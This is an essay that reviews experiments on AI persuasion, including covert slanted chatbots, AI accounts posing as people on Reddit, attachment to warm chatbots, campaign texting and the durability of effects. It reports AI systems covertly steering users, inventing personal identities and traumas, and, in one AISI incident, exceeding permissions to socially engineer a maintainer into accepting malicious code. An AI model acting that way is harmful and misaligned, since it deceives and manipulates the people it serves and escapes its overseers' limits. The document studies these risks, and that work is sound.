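The second experiment, with 1,097 people, used GPT-4 and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had measured opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how each person's views changed. Most people considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither made the shift smaller.

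This is a surprising result, given that short warnings removed about half of the effect of persuasive chatbots. A possible reason is that a person who reads a warning about a chatbot can respond by arguing with it, but a writer has no opponent. Williams-Ceci mentions three explanations for the shift:

- people adjust their opinion to match what they have written;
- they infer their opinion from what they have written;
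- the arguments they wrote about come to mind more easily afterwards.

In each case, the writer's own essay persuades her, and she has no particular reason to distrust it. However, the experiments weren't designed to tell these explanations apart, and they measured opinions only shortly after the writing. Nobody knows whether the effects of slanted suggestions would add up over a year or whether people would return to their earlier opinions between emails.

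### Recommendations from a chatbot that sells

Shoppers expect a shop to recommend things, so they can mistake a sales pitch for help. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. Participants believed they would receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the titles to promote, so the promoted books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

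Some people used an ordinary search page with promoted books at the top. The others talked with one of five leading models, which promoted the books in different ways. Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system favored. The detection score below is the average share of those answers that were correct, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

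| How the shop promoted books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

By chance alone, 20% of people would have chosen a promoted book. Talking to a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told it to promote those books, and then most people chose one. Only 22% of them reported any bias, though the researchers had not told the chatbot to be discreet. Those who did notice bias could usually name the book the chatbot was promoting.

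The warning and the labels had no statistically clear effect. They may have reduced the share of people choosing promoted books by as much as 12 percentage points, but they didn't protect most people. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label on a book but didn't connect it to the chatbot's enthusiasm. People can learn from a "Sponsored" label that there was a payment, but not that the chatbot will also talk down the alternatives.

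Playing down the alternatives seems to have mattered a great deal. The chatbot used superlatives for almost every sponsored book, but shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the others or described them flatly. It rarely made things up. A shopper who checked every statement about her chosen book might find nothing wrong, because the bias was in what the chatbot said or left out about the other books.

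When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, it became less pushy. It wrote 29 more words about sponsored books than about other books, compared with 67 more when it wasn't told to hide its aim, and it personalized its pitch less. This restraint seems to explain its weaker results. After the researchers accounted for differences in tactics and language, the gap between the two versions' results shrank from 20.5 points to 1.7. That analysis is only correlational, and the two versions ran about two weeks apart, but the explanation is plausible.

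Everyone could swap their chosen book for $1, and in every group more than 60% did, though the books cost $7.40 on average. People who care so little about a book have no strong reason to resist a recommendation. But Salvi and colleagues see a sign of real conviction in the swaps, because people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. When people learned about the sponsorship and could choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, and most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it.

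### Machines that pose as people

Someone who distrusts AI can't apply that distrust to an AI she mistakes for a person. The AI can also claim credibility that a chatbot known to be one lacks, for example by saying it has lived through something.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They ran 34 accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the system generated sixteen replies to a post, had a language model pick the most promising one, and published it after a random delay. For some replies, it first inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from what they had written before.

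The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the system had profiled them, and that its accounts had used invented identities and traumas to win arguments. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the draft paper was taken down.

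Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed 1,532 of them. The AI claimed an identity of its own in 43% and referred to the other person's identity or experiences in 46%. It appealed to personal experience in 65% of comments and to outside sources, such as laws or research, in 75%. Only 4% cited formal credentials. The AI claimed authority more often than human commenters on the forum did, and it was more combative.

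With these tactics, a person who would never take a machine's word might well take the word of someone who says he has been through the same thing, without knowing that he doesn't exist. Her refusal to defer to AI could be sincere, but she would have no reason to apply it to him.

The data can't show how well any of this worked. Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the publicly reported totals were 6 to 12 per account. But the archive doesn't record which model or method produced each comment, so we can't tell from it whether profiling or invented experience helped. People who post on that forum are also unusual in that they have asked to have their minds changed.

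Whether posing as a person makes an AI more persuasive probably depends on the topic. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which the same AI replies, on matters such as the best time of day to exercise, persuaded people more when they thought they were talking to an AI. They saw little point in arguing with something that couldn't change its mind, so they argued less. Ballot and colleagues found the opposite on COVID-19, where the AI did better when people took it for a human.

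Disguise gets AI into places where it would be unwelcome if people recognized it. According to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. AISI also describes an incident in its own testing in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do and used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source project to get malicious code accepted.

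### Attachment

A chatbot can also gain influence without arguing for anything, if people grow fond of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford studied this by having 2,028 British adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

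The researchers wanted to vary the chatbot's warmth by exact amounts, so they adjusted the model internally instead of giving it written instructions. They used a steering vector, a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a trait, in this case warmth. Adding the vector while the model writes makes it warmer, and subtracting it makes it colder. They made five versions of one model this way. The warmest joked, talked about its supposed feelings and showed an interest in friendship, while the coldest was formal and behaved like a tool. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their personal lives or British politics.

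At first, people found the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. But people's attachment grew over the month. They became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased faster with the warm versions. At the end of the study, 44% of people chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, although this was optional and took extra time. Moderately warm versions generally produced more attachment than very warm ones, which seem to have put people off.

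About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers consider a sign of dependency. The warm versions led to about one extra case for every 23 people who used them. Using them for four weeks did not measurably improve people's emotional health or social lives.

Users of the warm versions rated their chatbot about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. Their belief that AI systems really are conscious also rose by about 5 points, although nobody had set out to convince them of this. A group that talked with the chatbot only once showed no such change. Talking for a month with a chatbot that behaved as if it had feelings apparently persuaded users somewhat, without giving them an argument they could inspect.

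It is less clear that attachment makes people easier to steer. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. Warmth raised reliance by less than 3 points, but talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by almost 9, and that 9-point gap widened over the month.

A direct test of whether attachment makes people easier to persuade would have the chatbot start arguing for something in the fifth week, then compare people who had grown attached to a warm version with people who had used a cold one. Beth Barnes's scenario, in which a companion has as much influence as an opinionated partner, depends on the answer.

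### Whether hiding makes influence stronger

Hidden influence could be stronger because people don't resist what they don't notice, or weaker because a persuader that must stay hidden can't say much. Both effects can be real, and the experiments distinguish between them fairly well.

In the experiments below, the persuader behaved the same way and only the listener's knowledge changed. The listener's ignorance sometimes helped the persuader a lot and sometimes hardly at all, but it didn't clearly hurt the persuader in any of them. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who didn't know the chatbot's instructions moved about twice as far as people who did. Warnings didn't weaken the effect of slanted autocomplete, and labels barely weakened that of the bookselling chatbot. In *Just the facts*, telling people that the AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory didn't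 detectably reduce its effect, and their belief still fell by about 9 points.

The restraint a persuader needs to stay unnoticed usually weakens its influence, though being unnoticed does not in itself. The bookselling chatbot lost about 60% of its advantage over neutral descriptions when it had to be subtle. The stealthy political chatbot, which had to wait for an opening, had a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, though some of that loss may be because openings were rare rather than because its arguments were weak.

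Persuaders need less restraint to go unnoticed when their behavior fits what people expect. A chatbot that keeps arguing against someone's politics is conspicuous, but shoppers expect booksellers to praise novels, so most noticed nothing when a chatbot did the same, even when it made no effort to hide. Covert influence can also be stronger than open persuasion, as autocomplete persuaded people more than an open list of the same arguments did.

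When an AI supplies facts, whether it intends to persuade can hardly matter. One version of the AI in *Just the facts* had no instruction to persuade and only supplied information and counterarguments about the conspiracy theory. It lowered belief by about 12 points, no less than the version that was trying to persuade. A user who suspected a hidden motive would have been wrong, and she might have changed her mind anyway. The models that gave political information with only their natural slant had no such effect, perhaps because the facts about most political questions don't favor one side as clearly as the facts about most conspiracy theories do.

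Even weak hidden influence is a problem for people who rely on skepticism. Refusing to defer doesn't help them if they never see anyone asking for deference, and they won't suspect an intent to persuade unless something prompts them to. They could be suspicious of everything an AI helps with, including recipes, novels and half-finished sentences, but few people would put up with that for long, and they would lose a good deal of honest help.

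An operator has to choose between a weak influence on everyone and a strong one on those willing to listen. Based on figures from Velez and colleagues, an open conversation that moves people by 21 points would have the same total effect as eight weeks of covert influence on everyone if only about one user in twenty agreed to talk.

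## Whether persuasion reaches people outside experiments and lasts

Most experiments can't show how many people would choose to talk with a persuasive AI, because the researchers pay them to do it.

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Joan took the first step herself when she asked a chatbot about the candidates. Someone who deletes a campaign's text message unread never reaches the second step, however good its arguments are.

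### The price of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) used Zaller's steps to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning, beginning with the second step. In an experiment with 5,198 people, some talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting the policy. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. A second experiment compared a newer model with real campaign advertisements on three policies, and again the chatbot had no advantage.

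Since the two were about equally persuasive, the cost depended mainly on how expensive it was to reach people. The researchers priced the video as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip, at $50 per thousand showings. Viewers at home are less attentive than study participants, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. That reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 showings, at a cost of $100.

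For the chatbot, they bought real conversations in three ways and assumed that the full 5-point effect would survive:

| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with an offer of $1 for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the website for study participants | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the two assumptions differ so much. If the video kept the experts' median of 14% of its effect, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot's effect might also shrink, since people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with it than people from Prolific. But newer models are more persuasive. In the 2026 study by some of the same researchers, chatbots moved 20% of people on the tuition question, which would cut these costs by about a third if the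 same share of the effect lasted.

Chen and colleagues were more confident that chatbots would be hard to use on a large scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would gain around 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes, even at the 1% rate.

### Who answers

Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Most of the others probably scrolled past it as they would any other advertisement, so the low rate doesn't mean that they refused to talk politics with a machine.

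Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections tried using chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, adopted them although he was "personally pretty against AI." Such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day, more than any team of volunteers could. But Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more.

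Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1,700 reply. If its chatbot wins lasting support from 5 of every 100 people who reply, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the campaign gains 85 votes. A chatbot twice as persuasive would gain 170, while the original chatbot would gain 850 if 17,000 people replied. The reply rate has much more room to improve than the arguments do. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person.

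Not replying to messages protects many people from persuasion, but skepticism of AI may have little to do with why they don't reply. Many people ignore every campaign text, whoever wrote it. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the political texting business consider texting limited and annoying and don't expect AI to improve it. Others expect AI to revolutionize it, because a chatbot can answer voters' questions and record what they care about.

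Researchers could separate distrust of AI from lack of interest by sending people the same invitation to talk with either a chatbot or a volunteer. If far fewer people accepted the chatbot invitation, skepticism would be protecting them at the first of Zaller's steps, even if it did nothing at the second. Studies rarely look for this. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion forces exposure on people and doesn't ask whether they consider such outreach legitimate.

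AI can also make phone calls. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. Every agent had the same instructions and a randomly assigned male or female voice. Overall, the voice made no difference, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clash with stereotypes about women. Listeners evidently responded to the agent's apparent gender as well as to what it said. The researchers arranged these calls with study participants, so the experiment can't show how many people would stay on the line if a campaign's AI called them unexpectedly.

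### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked with debaters, canvassers and AI in their experiments. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated their opinions again 5 to 10 months after the conversation. For the conversations with follow-up ratings, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points.

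About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, people made a new decision about giving money, and the researchers detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

Most of the other follow-ups came sooner and found that more of the effect remained. They include the voter experiments in Lin and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

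| Experiment | Subject | Delay | Share of AI's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | College tuition for illegal immigrants | 5 weeks | About 40% |
| Lin and colleagues | Candidates | Over a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policies | 5 to 10 months | About 15% |

Conspiracy beliefs may have stayed weaker because the AI had answered each person's own evidence, and people seldom meet new evidence for an old theory. People keep hearing from both sides about policies and candidates, which may be why persuasion on those topics faded. Both Mercier's position and earlier field experiments give reason to expect such fading. In those experiments, campaigns changed people's preferences months before an election but not on election day.

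The difference that remained ten months later also suggests that people had not merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since such answers would give little reason for a difference to last. If AI had been more persuasive than humans because it made so many claims that people had no time to think of objections, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders', because opinions adopted without much thought usually fade quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign of that, though the human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to measure well.

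A persuader doesn't always need a lasting effect. A campaign can start the conversation three days before the vote, and a fraudster needs the victim to stay convinced only until the money is sent. An AI could also talk to the same person repeatedly. A 2-point effect ten months after one conversation is small, but nobody has yet measured the lasting effect of weekly conversations.

### From opinions to actions

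Until recently, researchers knew much more about how AI affects what people say than about how it affects what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI for about seven minutes. With most of them, the AI tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs, and had instructions not to reveal this aim. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

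In the first experiment, the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, and people gave the organization about 8 pence more of their study bonus. In the second, which used newer models and different instructions, the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 points.

However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the correlation between their effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment it was 0.18. Neither figure is precise, since with 15 combinations even a true correlation of 0.5 could produce a result this low. But the results for individual strategies point the same way. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways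 to change opinions, and the worst of the eight at getting signatures:

| Strategy | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies available, with the AI free to choose | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Leading the person from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The two effects probably happened to different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. Someone who has always opposed nuclear weapons doesn't need an argument to sign a petition against them and only needs to be asked and shown where to sign.

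This complicates the idea that skepticism protects people by making them examine what an AI tells them. Someone who already agrees with a petition has few claims to examine, so distrusting the AI's facts or refusing to defer to it gives her little reason not to sign. She may not need protection either, since she is acting on her own view. But turnout among each side's supporters can decide an election, so a campaign could benefit a good deal from an AI that got its supporters to vote without changing anyone's mind.

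Signing a petition is easy, and the researchers don't know whether the results would apply to harder decisions, such as getting vaccinated. They also paid people to take part. Because all eight strategies worked fairly well, they suspect that the main obstacle to influencing behavior this way is getting people to join the conversation.

### The argument that AI can't make people listen

Simon thinks attention will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, and that changing a view someone already holds is even harder. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, the political scientist Ethan Porter similarly said it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots" outside experiments.

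Tadepalli goes further and argues that if AI persuasion worked in the real world, we should see it by now. Midterm campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If those ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is good evidence against a huge effect, but it is a weak test of what the experiments measured. Viewers couldn't argue with the AI-made advertisements or question them, and political advertisements have small effects whoever makes them. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, so a larger error in the other direction could have hidden a modest gain for Republicans.

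Tadepalli's other main example is foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on groups that used its models for covert influence covers five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations failed at Zaller's first step, so they are weak evidence of how persuasive the posts would have been to an audience. The report also leaves out any operations that OpenAI didn't catch.

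He attributes the gap between experiments and the world to the experiments being "easy-mode persuasion," in which people volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and trust the AI by default. He is clearly right about attention. The point about weak beliefs is less convincing, because AI also shifted the views of likely Trump voters and people who believed in conspiracy theories. People also didn't always have reason to trust the AI. Everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, and it still shifted their views.

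### Three replies

Campaigns may get better at conversational texting, since the midterms were the first elections in which many of them tried it. But the reply rate could also fall, because some of the 1.7% may have replied only because a chatbot that speaks for a candidate was new to them. People may learn to ignore these texts as they ignore most of their email.

A better reply is that AI doesn't need to make people listen if they come to it with questions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters increasingly use these chatbots for election information and that the answers aren't always accurate. Voters can bring questions to campaign chatbots too. Convos, which builds them, told Deseret News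 (2026) that anyone who receives its text can write back at any time for the rest of the campaign.

Unlike a campaign, the company that runs the assistant on a voter's phone can rewrite the assistant's instructions. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot suggests that such a company would have little effect on users' views about issues they seldom raise. In the last weeks before an election, though, many users might raise the issue on which the company wanted to sway them.

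The last reply is that people may not notice successful persuasion. Tadepalli doubts that a post by an unknown account that sounded like a chatbot has changed anyone's mind, but people notice only the accounts that sound like chatbots. According to Linch, the University of Zurich's AI accounts on Reddit were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's real users. Getting attention on that forum was easy, but the experiment shows that effective AI persuasion can go on in public for months without the public knowing.

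However, the possibility that persuasion goes unnoticed is a poor reason to believe it has larger effects. A theory that treats a lack of evidence as a sign of successful persuasion would fit any evidence. Effects large enough to decide national elections would have to show up in the results or in surveys that follow the same voters over time.

### What each side should expect

If attention is the main obstacle, replies to campaign chatbots should stay rare, or become rarer, even as the models improve. The average effect across everyone a campaign contacts should stay close to zero. Campaigns that already have a way to reach people, such as a large membership or a popular candidate, should gain the most from AI.

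If AI persuasion does work outside experiments, its effects should appear first where people start the conversation themselves. If researchers randomly varied an assistant's political slant before an election, the slant should change how its users vote, mainly among those who ask it about the election. People might also reply to chatbots more often as they get used to dealing with businesses and public offices through them.

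Election results alone won't answer this question, because the effects at present reply rates are too small to see. An experiment comparing texted voters with untexted ones would need roughly five million people in each group to reliably detect a gain of 85 votes per 100,000. It would be more practical to wait until people replied, then randomly assign half of them to a persuasive chatbot and half to one that only explained how to vote. If the true effect among those who replied was 5 percentage points, about 1,600 people in each group would be enough, and a campaign could fill both groups by texting fewer than 200,000 voters. Multiplying the result by the reply rate would give the average effect on everyone the campaign had texted.

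## What happens to skepticism if persuasive ability keeps rising

In experiments so far, warnings and disclosures have removed up to about half of the chatbots' persuasive effect. Whether they would work as well against a much more persuasive system depends on how persuasive ability grows and on how suspicion protects people.

### Where the gains come from

The 2025 study of 19 models by Hackenburg and colleagues is the largest attempt to find out what makes one model more persuasive than another. The largest models used more than ten thousand times as much computing power in their initial training as the smallest, and each tenfold increase came with about 1.6 points of extra persuasive effect. The leading models of the time had an effect of about 10.6 points. If the trend continued that far, doubling that effect through computing power alone would take nearly five million times as much.

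Among the models that companies had prepared for public use, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both were probably much larger. An older version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, moved people by 8.6 points. The two versions differed in their post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text.

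| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the computing power | 3.2 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to argue from information, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

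With the reply-selection method, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. People with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive system without the safeguards on commercial ones. The estimated effect of combining the best settings was 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed, compared with 15.9 for everyone.

Personalization helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave models each person's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes facts such as age and party, but no method added more than a point. This is fairly strong evidence that AI won't gain much by tailoring its reasons to each listener, at least when it knows only a few facts about them.

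Progress in other abilities doesn't reliably make a model more persuasive either. Chen and colleagues note that when Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. That was about twice the score of an OpenAI model released three months earlier, yet Grok 4 was generally the least persuasive model tested in their 2026 paper. They also tested one set of models in August and a mostly newer set in November. Each set changed the minds of about 14% of people on the minimum wage, though the August models argued only one side.

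Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that general progress has made models substantially more persuasive, because newer models beat campaign advertisements and an older one hadn't. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes an increase in persuasive ability. Both claims are compatible with the 2025 results if the improvement came mostly from training methods. Such progress is hard to forecast, because a new method could add several points at once, or a year could pass with no gains.

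### Whether there is a ceiling

Reading speed limits how many claims an AI can make to someone in a conversation. In the debater experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation. Reading that at 240 words a minute would take about eight minutes, and the median conversation lasted 14. Persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of claims by the same factor. The unconstrained AI made about three times as many claims as the constrained one and was 4.2 points more persuasive. If the pattern held, the next 4 points would take about 110 claims and 24 minutes of reading.

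The opinion scale also limits how much persuasion researchers can measure, because someone who starts at 70 can't move up by more than 30 points. A person already at 100 may still be persuaded to go from agreeing with a policy to campaigning for it.

Firm beliefs and rival messages may matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) cite theories, including Mercier's, that imply hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that many messages compete for attention outside experiments, and that people can ignore sources they don't like. If two campaigns had equally persuasive systems and reached the same voters, much of their influence might cancel out, however strong both systems became.

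However, people have mistaken a limit on persuaders for a limit on listeners before. Human persuaders in the debater experiments seemed to be near a ceiling. Those in the same group typically differed by less than a point once the researchers adjusted for luck, and coaching brought no clear improvement. Yet the AI, which could write faster, moved opinions several points further than they did. Someone who had studied only the human persuaders might have concluded that a short text conversation couldn't move opinions much further.

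The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have refuted or will soon refute Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. The debater experiments refute any general claim that trained humans are already as persuasive as anyone can be in a text conversation. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion was about getting people to act against their own interest, which those experiments didn't test.

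A system could also become more persuasive without writing more words. The method that chose among 12 replies used the same strategy for all of them, and the researchers expect choosing among strategies to work better. A system might also copy whichever kind of human persuader suits each listener, since someone unmoved by a debater may give in to a preacher or a salesman. But if people differed that much in what persuades them, personalization should have helped more.

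Longer contact with users may be a more promising route to greater persuasion. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) suggested that humanlike systems would become more persuasive as they formed continuing relationships with users. Nobody has tested this properly, because most experiments consist of one conversation, with no prior relationship between the person and the AI.

Several AI agents together might persuade people whom one agent can't. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in which a person and a second AI agent both listened to an AI persuader. People changed their attitudes more when the second agent said it was convinced than when it remained unconvinced. The effect was stronger if all three had chatted beforehand. A skeptic who discounts what one chatbot says might not think to discount another's apparent agreement.

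Text also leaves out cues a persuader could use, such as tone of voice or a listener's physical reactions. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more persuasive when it secretly adapted to signals from their bodies, even though it asked fewer questions and the conversations were shorter. When the researchers revealed the sensing halfway through, the ratings dropped, but the direction in which people's attitudes moved didn't clearly change. Since the disclosure always came at the midpoint, the drop may have had other causes, such as boredom.

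These arguments give reason to expect a limit on how persuasive one short text conversation can be, and current systems may be close to it. They give much less reason to expect a limit on how persuasive a system could be over a year of daily contact.

### Skepticism as a discount

Three simple models illustrate how skepticism might fare if persuasive ability kept rising. None is a forecast, and real skepticism probably works in more than one of these ways.

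One possibility is that suspicion removes a fixed share of any persuasive effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing persuasive intent cut the effect in half, from 12.6 points to 6.3. If a later system were twice as persuasive, people who saw the same disclosure would move 12.6 points, as far as people who don't see it move today.

A voter who starts at 40 and sees the disclosure stays opposed to the policy today. The stronger chatbot would move her to about 53, in favor of the policy, even though her suspicion would prevent 12.6 points of change instead of 6.3. To keep her shift as small as it is today, her suspicion would have to remove three quarters of the stronger chatbot's effect.

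She would be worse off if suspicion removed a fixed number of points instead of a fixed share:

| | Effect today (points) | Effect if ability doubles (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Disclosure removes half | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Disclosure removes 6.3 points | 6.3 | 18.9 |

The evidence doesn't yet show which is closer to the truth. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr divided their 60 policies by how persuadable people had been in earlier research, the disclosure removed 6.2 points in the less persuadable half and 7.6 in the more persuadable half. We would expect an increase like this if the disclosure removed a fixed share of the persuasive effect, but chance could easily have produced it. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that the percentage removed by their warning varied between topics, though their estimates for single topics were imprecise.

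The share certainly varies. In the bookselling experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the warning and labels had little effect on what people chose. The researchers suggest that people found a later explanation, which called the experiment a study of AI manipulation, much more informative than the labels. A discount probably depends on whether people understand what the system is doing, and a better persuader might make that harder to see.

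### Skepticism as a gate

Skepticism may also keep people from talking to a system at all. If 1% of people talk to a chatbot that moves them by 13 points, the average shift across the population is 0.13 points. A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise that to 0.26.

As long as skepticism keeps most people from listening, better arguments can't raise this average very far. If everyone started at 50 and a chatbot moved the 1 percent who listen all the way to 100, the average would rise by only half a point.

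Skepticism may not keep people away from persuasive AI. People wary of a campaign's text messages may still use an assistant that books their trains and explains their test results, and the more useful it becomes, the more they give up by avoiding it. Better systems might also write more tempting invitations to talk, though these would only work on people who read them.

An average also doesn't tell us who the 1% are. If they include a few ministers or newspaper editors, persuading them could have large consequences even if the average shifts only slightly. As with Joan's sister, people who refuse to talk to the system may still hear its case from those who do.

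### Skepticism as a target

A system could also try to persuade people to stop being suspicious. Suppose a person's suspicion initially removes half of a 12.6-point effect, and each conversation halves the share that suspicion removes. If she discusses a new policy each time and the system gets no better at arguing about policies, she moves 6.3 points in the first conversation, 9.5 in the second, 11.0 in the third and 11.8 in the fourth. After a few more, she is almost as persuadable as someone who was never suspicious.

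This is the only one of the three models in which skepticism becomes irrelevant in the strict sense of making no difference. In the discount model, skepticism can be too weak but still prevents some change, and in the gate model it protects whoever stays behind the gate. Here that protection disappears, and greater persuasive ability would speed up the loss, though the example shows that this can happen without it.

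*What level of capabilities are we talking about here?*, a reply in an online debate about AI advisers, argues that an AI may not need to be especially good at persuasion if decision-makers have seen it succeed at many tasks and it controls much of the information they receive. They might be right to trust it on those tasks, but the trouble would start when they also trusted it on questions whose answers they couldn't check.

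But suspicion can also be hard to remove. A suspicious person discounts what a system says about its own honesty along with everything else, so the most suspicious people should be the slowest to relax. Suspicion can also grow with experience. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had seen through one of Claude's wrong answers were less likely to follow its later advice. To reduce suspicion, a system would have to avoid getting caught, which might mean giving honest advice most of the time.

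### An experiment that could decide between them

Warnings roughly halved the persuasive effect of models from both 2025 and 2026. Orchinik and Rand used GPT-4.1 and the newer Grok 4.5, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used GPT-5.6. We would expect these similar reductions if skepticism removed a fixed share of the effect, but the comparison is weak because the experiments differed in country, topics, wording of the warning and how they measured change. The newer models may also not have been much more persuasive than GPT-4.1, in which case the comparison is little help in judging what happens as persuasive ability rises.

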